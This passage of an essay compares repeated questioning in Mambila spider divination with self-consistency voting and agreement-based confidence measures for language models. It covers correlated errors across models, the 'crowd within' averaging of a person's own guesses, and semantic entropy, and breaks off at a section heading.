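Like the Azande, the Mambila checked their oracle carefully. Zeitlyn writes that at every session they repeated a question in the same pot with the stick and stone swapped, which exposed any animal that always pushed the cards the same way. They also asked questions with known answers, such as "Am I here?" or "Will I eat maize porridge today?", and abandoned a pot that kept answering wrongly. In principle they believed an answer only if several pots gave it, but Zeitlyn never saw this become an issue. Diviners read most conflicting results as adding detail to a single answer. When two results contradicted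 each other outright, they either took this as a criticism of the question or dismissed it as an aberration.

### Forty-two questions in six hours

On 30 January 1987 a man in his late thirties named Wong consulted Bi, an elder and well-known diviner. Wong's young daughter had been ill with malaria for some days. He wanted to know whether witchcraft had caused the illness, and whether a *sua* oath would protect her. People who take this oath, often over the killing of a chicken, swear not to cause illness. The oath also threatens death to anyone else who intends harm.

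*Mambila Traditional Religion*, Zeitlyn's doctoral thesis (1989), describes the session, which lasted six hours and included 42 questions, not all of them about the child. The first question was whether Zeitlyn's grant money would be waiting for him in the capital. The cards fell in a pattern that foretold death. Bi's own daughter was in labour, so he asked about her until a result pointed to illness in someone else, and then went back to the money. When another omen of death appeared, he asked a further question and learned that it concerned an animal, and the men suggested that somebody was slaughtering a cow. Three days later Wong heard that a boy had died that day in a nearby hamlet, and decided that the omen had referred to him. Garfinkel's students had reinterpreted earlier answers in the same way.

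The contradiction about the oath came late in the session. The men were using two spiders at once, so they sometimes asked a new question before looking at the answer to an earlier one.

| Question | What the men asked | How they read the result |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Will the oath end the problem? | No (they looked only after asking question 37) |
| 34 | A similar question, to the second spider | Use the oath, not another treatment |
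| 35 | Question 33 again | No, the oath will not end it |
| 36 | Is the witch a man or a woman? | A woman |
| 37 | Will the oath end it, or is there other witchcraft, such as something buried? | The oath |
| 38 | Is there something buried, or will the oath end it? | The oath |

After question 35, the men had learned both that they should use the oath and that it would not work. They inferred that witchcraft was involved and asked about the witch's sex. The answer, "a woman", matched earlier results that had pointed to trouble among the women of Wong's household. His wife and a female relative had long quarrelled over the use of a field, and the men assumed without checking that the results referred to them. Quarrels over land were a typical reason for taking the oath, since the two sides swear not to harm each other by witchcraft, so the oath now seemed suitable again.

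The men had one remaining worry, which they had not considered before. A witch might have buried a harmful substance that would keep working, whatever anyone swore, until somebody found and destroyed it. The men asked about this twice, and both results favoured the oath. From then on they ignored the answers that had gone the other way, and the child recovered.

### Did the contradiction help?

Zeitlyn thinks that it did. It made the men stop and consider a danger they had overlooked, and once they had ruled it out they returned to their main question. He sums up several of Garfinkel's findings in one maxim, that people can defuse a contradiction by treating it as a rejection of the question. He also points out that the breaks in the questioning came at or just after the contradictions, so the contradictions mattered to the diviners and not only to an outside observer. In a later article,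 *Divination and Ontologies* (Zeitlyn, 2021), he adds that rephrasing questions helps to keep futures open.

Zeitlyn also considers a more cynical account, in which the oath was the standard response to an illness and everybody knew how the session would end. The anthropologist Ernest Gellner suggested to him that divination was like a game of Twenty Questions that goes on until the players get the answer they want. Zeitlyn accepts that the oath was a likely outcome, but he rejects the cynical account because it ignores the diviners' reasoning and their evident belief in what they were doing. One could compare them to a doctor who often prescribes the same drug but still thinks about each patient.

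Even sincere diviners can follow a procedure that leads where they expect. Of the five results about the oath, three favoured it and two did not, and five tosses of a fair coin split three to two in one direction or the other 62.5% of the time. Only the two unfavourable results came from putting the same question to both spiders, so by the Mambila's own rule about agreement between pots, "the oath will not end it" had good support. The men overrode that answer with questions that instead offered a choice between the oath and buried witchcraft. An answer in favour of the oath then ruled out buried witchcraft, but it did not explain why both spiders had earlier indicated that the oath would fail.

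If every result is random and diviners stop only when two in a row favour the oath, they will stop within five questions 59% of the time and within ten 86% of the time. Nobody needs to cheat, or even to notice that unfavourable answers lead to more questions while favourable ones end the session. Roman magistrates who sacrificed until the signs were good followed the same rule openly.

Zeitlyn is right that the contradiction widened the inquiry, but it did not make the conclusion any more reliable. A spider that moves cards at random can prompt people to think of buried witchcraft, as a checklist might, but its moves are not evidence of whether they should worry about it. Two random answers in a row would have dismissed the danger one time in four, whether or not it was real. If the results had favoured buried witchcraft, the men might well have gone looking for it, which counts against the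 idea that the ending was fixed from the start. One session cannot show how often results change what people do. Zeitlyn's later book, *Mambila Divination*, draws on more than 600 cases, and it would help to know how many ended in a course of action that the client had not expected.

Wrong conclusions harmed some people. In Somié, the chief's court accepted spider divination as evidence of witchcraft if two respected diviners with no personal interest in the case had carried it out. The chief could then send the accused to the national courts, where the diviners testified and sentences ran from six months to ten years. Several villagers had spent over a year in custody before being acquitted. Divination could also affect whether sick people were treated. When Zeitlyn asked what happened if divination foretold a death but the patient recovered after treatment, the indignant reply was that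 they do not treat a patient if divination predicts death. Such a prediction can therefore help to cause the patient's death, which then seems to confirm it.

In the 1980s Zeitlyn never heard the Mambila express the kind of doubt that Garfinkel's suspicious students felt. Years later he collected life histories and asked what part divination had played at moments of crisis. He told the anthropologist Stephan Feuchtwang in an interview that even diviners seemed to have been reluctant to divine at such times, and that more people than he expected had tried divination, disliked the answers and never gone back. He thinks anthropologists have spent too much time talking to diviners and too little talking to their clients. Anyone who studies only the sessions that take place can easily miss the clients who gave up, like the students who no longer wanted to continue.

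## Asking a language model many times and taking a vote

Mambila diviners held that an answer should be believed only if several pots gave it. Software developers apply a similar rule to a single language model. They ask it the same question many times, without showing it its earlier answers, and keep the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google, introduced the method and named it self-consistency.

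### How the vote works

The method has three steps. A prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, a format known as a chain of thought. The software then samples many responses at a moderate temperature (0.5 or 0.7 in the original experiments), so that the reasoning varies. Finally, a program extracts the last answer from each response, ignores the reasoning and keeps the most common answer. If $a_i$ is the final answer in response $i$, and there are $m$ responses, the winner is

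$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if response $i$ ends in the answer $a$ and 0 if it does not.

One of the test problems was to find the distance between two stops on Henry's 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When the software always took the most probable token, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to end at the same answer, whereas mistakes lead to many different ones.

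Voting does not check the reasoning behind an answer. In one response, the model correctly said that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but it relied on slightly wrong population figures.

Some researchers instead use "self-consistency" to mean that a model's answers to related questions fit together. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that puts A to the left of B and B to the left of C, but C between A and B. They add that answers can fit together perfectly and still be false, as in an imaginary world where every country lies at the North Pole.

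The 2022 results were large. The table shows them for PaLM-540B, then Google's biggest model, with 40 samples per question.

| Test | Single most probable response | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several facts) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| ARC-challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% |

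A much weaker model, UL2-20B, gained only about 3 points on GSM8K, from 4.1% to 7.3%. Most of the benefit came from the first few samples, so Wang and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the response, but this did no better than a plain count because the model gave nearly all its responses about the same probability. Althoubi (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five sets of questions in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain count.

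### When the most likely answer is wrong

Suppose 70% of a set of yes/no questions are ordinary and 30% are trick questions. Each time the model is asked, it has an 80% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly and a 20% chance of answering a trick question correctly. A single answer is then right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time.

| Answers in the vote | Right on ordinary questions | Right on trick questions | Right overall |
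|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 67.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 69.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Adding votes can never raise the model's accuracy above 70%, and a vote of five already brings most of the gain. On the trick questions, voting makes the model worse, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for voters who are right less than half the time. A single answer to a trick question is right only by luck, one time in five. A vote of five is right only if at least three of its answers are, which happens less than 6% of the time.

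Voting helps on average here because it raises accuracy on the ordinary questions more than it lowers accuracy on the trick questions, but in other cases it can lower average accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time on 60% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, a single answer is right 73% of the time, while a very large vote is right only 60% of the time.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting helps and hurts two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model answered, at least 64 times, each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Voting raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The largest drops on single questions were 46 or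 47 percentage points, and the largest gains were 66 or 70.

Those percentages make voting sound worse than it was. They count a question as harmed whether its chance of a right answer fell from 10% to zero or dropped by 47 points, and voting slightly improved the chance of a right answer on a random question. These models also scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they met far more trick questions than a strong model would. In practice, users cannot tell which questions are the trick ones. Bahuguna tried accepting the winner of the first eight answers when at least three quarters of them agreed and taking the full vote otherwise, but this was no more accurate than always taking the full vote.

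When there are more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the right one even if the model is wrong most of the time. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and three wrong ones come up 20% of the time each, a large vote will almost always be right. It will almost always be wrong if the right answer still comes up 40% of the time but half of the answers are the same wrong one. Voting therefore depends on the mistakes being scattered, as Wang and colleagues assumed.

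### Do current models still gain from a vote?

The most widely used models are now reasoning models, and their mistakes are less scattered. Althoubi showed this with two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can run with its reasoning mode on or off, so that the comparison is between a model and itself. For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers, picked at random, were the same:

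$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n (n - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers to the question and $n_a$ is the number that gave the particular wrong answer $a$. Suppose that three of eight answers are right. If the five wrong ones all differ, $C$ is 0 and the right answer wins the vote. If four of them are the same, $C$ is 12/20 = 0.6, and the wrong answer wins by four to three.

The measure was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also made the model wrong less often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, and only on these questions can the pattern of wrong answers decide a vote. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, going from one answer to eight added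 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but the reasoning models started at about 95%, and both kinds of model closed about a quarter of the gap between their starting score and 100%.

The stronger a model is on a given kind of question, the less a vote can improve its accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. The model scored 98% with one response, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, which used about fifteen times as many tokens as one. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, while using about twenty times as many tokens. The test had 250 questions, so that gain amounts to one more correct answer.

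Loo concludes that routine voting is wasteful, which is fair for easy questions. But voting removed four fifths of Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining errors. That may be worth fifteen times the price when a mistake would be serious, although the difference is at most eight problems. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and voting can help them even less on tests where their scores are already nearly perfect.

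Taking a vote among only a few answers has had mixed results. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote of three roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on Winogrande, a test of common sense, and by 2.5 points on GPQA. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so that drop could be chance. In the same paper, a vote of three did help when the model first reviewed and revised each answer, but the cost was much higher.

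One way to take fewer samples is to stop once the answers converge. Loo cites a 2023 method that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples this way and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. It stops when any answer is clearly ahead, whereas the Roman magistrate kept sacrificing until the signs were good.

### Answers with no single final value

A program can count how many responses end in "25", but it cannot easily determine how many essays, diagnoses or travel plans agree. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions whose answers come from a fixed set. They suggested it could extend to open text given a good way to tell whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

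One solution is to use a second model as a referee. In Loo's experiments, the referee read all the sampled responses and picked the most consistent answer. This works for any kind of text, but the result also depends on the referee's judgement. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples, which Loo attributes to stray wrong responses that the referee could not filter out. The drop may also be noise, because the test is small.

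Another approach is to break each response into separate claims and keep those that appear in most responses. This can delete true and useful facts, because it counts leaving out a claim the same as denying it. For example, only one of Claude's two answers about HTTPS mentioned the check on a site's identity. If most responses left that check out, the vote would delete it.

Voting also works poorly for questions with several good answers. When Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the same customer comments twice, it gave two lists of top themes with little in common. A vote over many such lists would keep the themes the model names most often, which may not be the ones that matter most to customers. A theme it names less often might be just as well founded.

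### Why the same mistakes come back

All the answers in a vote come from one model with one set of training data. Each answer is sampled at random, but training sets the odds. If the model learned a common misconception, that misconception influences every sample.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that such errors can persist across repeated questions and different prompts. Students in a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI models each question 50 times. They wrote their own prompts, and several students often had the same question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, for every student who asked, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed on something wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and was answering without reasoning first, so newer models will make fewer such errors.

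Statisticians measure shared mistakes by the correlation between errors, which is 0 if a mistake in one answer makes a mistake in another no more likely, and 1 if the two are always wrong together. In the example with ordinary and trick questions, the correlation between errors in two answers from the same model is 0.32, even though the software draws each answer separately. A wrong answer suggests a trick question, which the model will probably get wrong again.

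### Asking a second chatbot

Asking a chatbot from another company is a limited remedy, because companies train their models on much of the same text and the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another set of questions, with 349 models, two wrong models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

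Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, whoever made them. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A user who compares models from two companies may therefore be consulting very similar models without knowing it.

Shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If $k$ advisers have an average error correlation of $r$, a standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent advisers they are worth:

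$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of nine models is worth. The models came from seven families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time, but the panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel.

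The correlation may be partly due to the test, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, and some of the shared "errors" are defensible readings. Still, the same calculation for human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

The correlations were higher still for predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the range earlier research found for human forecasters, would be equivalent to 2.1. Some correlation is unavoidable for people as well as models, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction.

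A vote among models can also do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote rejected a right answer. The Chinese general Luan Shu faced a similar problem when he followed three good advisers against eight others.

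Chen (2026) generalized this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* A method that always chooses one of the models' answers must fail whenever all the models are wrong. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, though this is a rough figure based on 17 problems. When Chen asked science questions in free-response form instead of multiple choice, every model missed the same 12.7%. Multiple choice hides some of these shared failures because at least one model in a large group will usually pick the right one of four options by luck. Combining models rarely beat using the single best one, but among models of similar quality, a mix of different models did better than repeated samples from one.

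The benefit of a second chatbot depends on both its accuracy and how its errors overlap with those of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If two models are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

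The table applies this to a first chatbot that is wrong on 10% of yes/no questions. The correlation of 0.36 is the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of open models from the same family, and 0.26 is their average for pairs from different families.

| Second chatbot | Its error rate | Error correlation | Both wrong | Share of the first one's mistakes it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
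| Independent errors | 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |

A second chatbot catches many mistakes, but far fewer than an independent adviser would. Its accuracy matters more than whether it comes from the same model family as the first. In measurements, pairs from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, and pairs from different families did so 8.9% of the time. A different method of reading the models' verdicts reversed the order. Both methods took the verdict from the model's internal activity, not from its written answer. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Someone who knows which chatbot is more accurate should ask that one first.

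Reversing the question exposes some shared errors, as it did for the Azande. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two." If two models accept both claims, both have made a mistake, and we can tell without knowing the right answer. The check misses cases where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those replies are as consistent as correct ones. Once the researchers had corrected for a tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers.

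### Asking one person twice

People's answers vary too, and psychologists have tested whether a person can improve an estimate by estimating again. Numerical estimates can be averaged instead of put to a vote. *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom* gives the example of someone who guesses 25 and then 35 when the truth is 40. The average, 30, is closer than the first guess but not as close as the second.

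If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of the two guesses, the squared error of their average is

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} - \left(\frac{e_1-e_2}{2}\right)^2.$$

In the example, the errors are −15 and −5, so the squared error of the average is 125 − 25 = 100. Averaging two guesses never gives a larger squared error than the guesses have on average. It makes no difference when the guesses are identical and helps more the further apart they are.

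In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (*Measuring the crowd within again*, 2014) repeated the experiment with Belgian students, following a plan they had registered in advance. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

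| Experiment | Second guess | First guess | Second guess alone | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | At once | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | After three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | At once | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | After three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every row the second guess was worse than the first, but the average beat both. Vul and Pashler also found that waiting three weeks doubled the improvement over the first guess, from 47 to 95. In the replication, waiting made no difference (48 against 50). Judging by the formula, this was because two effects cancelled out. After three weeks the students' two guesses were further apart, typically by about 19 percentage points instead of 16, which should have helped, but their second guesses had also got worse by more. Steegen and colleagues call the evidence on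 delay mixed.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get a different second guess without making people wait. They asked people for the dates of historical events, then told some of them to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and give another. They called this dialectical bootstrapping. According to the British Psychological Society, the average of these people's two answers was 4.1% more accurate than their first, and 72% of them benefited. For participants who gave their best estimate both times, averaging improved accuracy by 0.3%.

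That comparison is disputed. People who simply estimate again often repeat their first answer, so averaging the two changes nothing. Critics found that arguing against oneself had no advantage on measures of accuracy that do not depend on how often people repeat themselves. They concluded that people may sense when they cannot improve on their first answer. According to *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, researchers still disagree about how to measure the effect and how robust it is. There is solid evidence that averaging two different guesses helps, but weaker evidence for any particular way of producing the second one.

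Steegen and colleagues explain that the effect suggests a person's knowledge is a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and each guess is a sample from that range. A language model literally produces answers this way. For both, averaging more samples brings the result closer to the centre of the range, which may be far from the truth. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, the average of two guesses made three weeks apart was still typically off by 21 percentage points.

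## Agreement between answers as a measure of confidence

A majority vote ignores how much a model's answers agree. If a model answers a question 40 times, the vote picks the most common answer whether all 40 answers agreed or only 15 did. The agreement rate, the share of answers that match the most common one, could help a user tell when the model is unsure. The Azande similarly rejected a verdict when the two tests gave conflicting results. But the agreement rate is useful as a warning only if the model's answers vary more when it is wrong than when it is right.

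### Measuring how far answers differ in meaning

Free text is harder to compare than numbers because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sorted a model's answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread. They called this measure semantic entropy.

The software first samples about ten answers to a question. A second language model then compares them, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. As replies to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" belong together. If $p_c$ is the share of the answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

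$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning. Their entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Unlike the agreement rate, entropy also depends on how the minority answers split. Ten answers split 7 to 3 also have an agreement rate of 70%, but their entropy is only 0.61 because the three dissenting answers share one meaning.

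This version only counts answers. The main version in the paper also weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but the two performed about equally well. Counting works even when a chatbot's maker keeps the probabilities private.

The grouping step can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year does not imply the day, so the software put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

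Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when a model was repeatedly asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a similar one. They state that their method does not help when a model is wrong in the same way every time, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

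### Results from 2024 to 2026

The original tests used six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions, because with the passages the models made too few mistakes to study.

They scored each method by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning, averaged 0.691, and a method that had the model judge whether its own answer was true averaged 0.698.

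The paper also adapted the method to longer texts, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with little coverage online. The software split each biography into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. It then measured how much the new answers and the original claim differed. This method does not penalize a true claim for being missing from other responses, as counting the responses that include it would.

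Later results vary more. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested semantic entropy on four small models answering trivia questions, and its AUROC ranged from 0.752 for Gemma 3 to 0.884 for Llama 3.2. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy on its own scored only 0.595, little better than chance, while a detector that combined it with 30 other measures reached 0.825 in its best run. How well semantic entropy works therefore depends heavily on the model and the questions.

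Phillips and colleagues found part of the reason in the small model Qwen3-4B. Many of its answers had an entropy close to zero, including both correct answers and mistakes. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer would be right. Combining the classifier with entropy generally worked better than using entropy alone. But training the classifier requires access to that internal activity and at least several hundred answers already marked right or wrong, so ordinary chatbot users cannot do this themselves.

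### Why unanimous answers can be wrong

The earlier example of ordinary and trick questions shows the limit of any measure based on agreement. The model gets ordinary questions right 80% of the time and trick questions right 20% of the time. On an ordinary question, five answers are all right with a probability of 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 32.8%. On a trick question, five answers are all wrong with the same probability. Unanimous answers are therefore equally common on both kinds of question, and since 70% of the questions are ordinary, they are right 70% of the time.

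A single answer is right 62% of the time, so unanimity helps a little. But a user who assumed the errors in the five answers were independent would calculate 0.62<sup>5</sup> / (0.62<sup>5</sup> + 0.38<sup>5</sup>) and be 92% confident. Measuring entropy instead of counting matches makes no difference, because the model's answers are just as consistent when it is misled. With many samples, they split 80 to 20 on both kinds of question, so the entropy is 0.50 on both.

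Tests on real models support this. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and separated the mistakes that it repeated every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying mistakes, but 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The second result is almost true by definition, since a mistake that never varies has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible score. More worryingly, varying mistakes were much rarer in the larger Qwen and Llama models than in the smaller ones, but repeated mistakes were not. If newer models follow the same pattern, a growing share of their remaining mistakes will be ones that asking again cannot reveal.

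Asking a different model can reveal some of the mistakes that a model repeats every time. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a mistake every time, the larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases. This is compatible with the finding that two models often choose the same option when both are wrong, because the other 90.4% of cases include every question that Llama answered correctly.

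Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out when a high agreement rate guarantees a right answer. If the most common wrong answer to a question never makes up more than half of the wrong answers, it cannot make up more than half of all the answers, so any answer that does must be right. No such guarantee exists if all the wrong answers are the same. Khanbayov and Kurban also measured three models that read charts. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, that answer typically made up between two thirds and three quarters of the wrong answers, which is more than the guarantee allows. A user cannot measure this share without knowing the right answers.

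### Checking agreement against accuracy

An adviser is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers that it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Checking whether an agreement rate is calibrated requires a set of questions with known answers. The tester asks the model each question several times, groups the questions by agreement rate, and compares each group's rate with the share of its most common answers that are right. With five answers to each question, the example above gives these results:

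| Split of the five answers | Agreement rate | Share of questions | Most common answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 32.8% | 70.0% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 41.6% | 69.4% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 25.6% | 62.0% |

Only the bottom row is close to calibrated. Researchers summarise such a table by the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_g - \text{conf}_g\right|,$$

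where $n_g$ is the number of questions in group $g$, $N$ is the total number, and $\text{acc}_g$ and $\text{conf}_g$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Here it is 0.328 × 0.30 + 0.416 × 0.106 + 0.256 × 0.02, or about 0.15, so the agreement rate misses the truth by 15 percentage points on average.

A confidence measure can have a small calibration error and still not be useful. An adviser that is right 62% of the time and attaches "62% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone choose which answers to check. A good measure also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which the AUROC tests.

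A check like this needs plenty of questions. If a group's true accuracy is 70%, a sample of 50 questions will often show anything from 64% to 76%. The number of answers per question matters too, because agreement rates from small samples are too high on average, as Khanbayov and Kurban prove. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, so its true agreement rate is 50%. Three answers split either 3–0, an agreement rate of 100%, or 2–1, a rate of 67%, and the average over many such questions is 75%. Measuring the share of matching pairs instead avoids the bias. All three pairs match in a 3–0 split and one of the three matches in a 2–1 split, so the average is 50%, the true probability that two answers match.

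### What recent measurements found

Ding ran this kind of check on the 50 answers per question that the graduate students had collected from OpenAI models. The table covers GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

| Model | Right overall | Results with at least 80% agreement | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
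| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

The largest model, GPT-4.1, agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the least useful guide to accuracy. Someone who trusted it only when at least 80% of its answers matched would have been right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for always trusting its most common answer. Relying on agreement improved accuracy much more with the small model, especially when it wrote out its reasoning first. In a smaller check on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 also agreed with itself more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 without being more accurate. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. Their overall accuracy differed by only two or three questions, which could easily be chance.

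These models are well behind the current ones, and GPQA is a hard test whose official answers may sometimes be wrong. Agreement also depends on what stays the same each time a question is asked. Ding's students saw the four options in a fixed order. When Ding shuffled them for 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. Some of its agreement had come from an option's position in the list.

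A stricter test of agreement changes the order of the answer options each time a question is asked. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) put each question to its models eight times with the options in different orders. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chose the same option all eight times on 46.0% of the questions, and was right on 81.8% of those. GLM-5.3-Flash was unanimous on 35.0% and right on 82.2% of those. Two versions of Jev, the system that the paper examines, were unanimous more often, on 57.7% to 59.1% of the questions, but right on only about 62% or 63% of those. Unanimous answers were therefore wrong nearly one time in five for Qwen and GLM, and more than one time in three for Jev.

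Khanbayov and Kurban got a similar benefit from varying how charts were drawn. They plotted the same data in eight styles, with different colours, fonts and plotting software, so the right answer stayed the same. For all three models, agreement across the eight drawings predicted accuracy better than agreement across eight answers to one drawing.

### Turning agreement into a percentage

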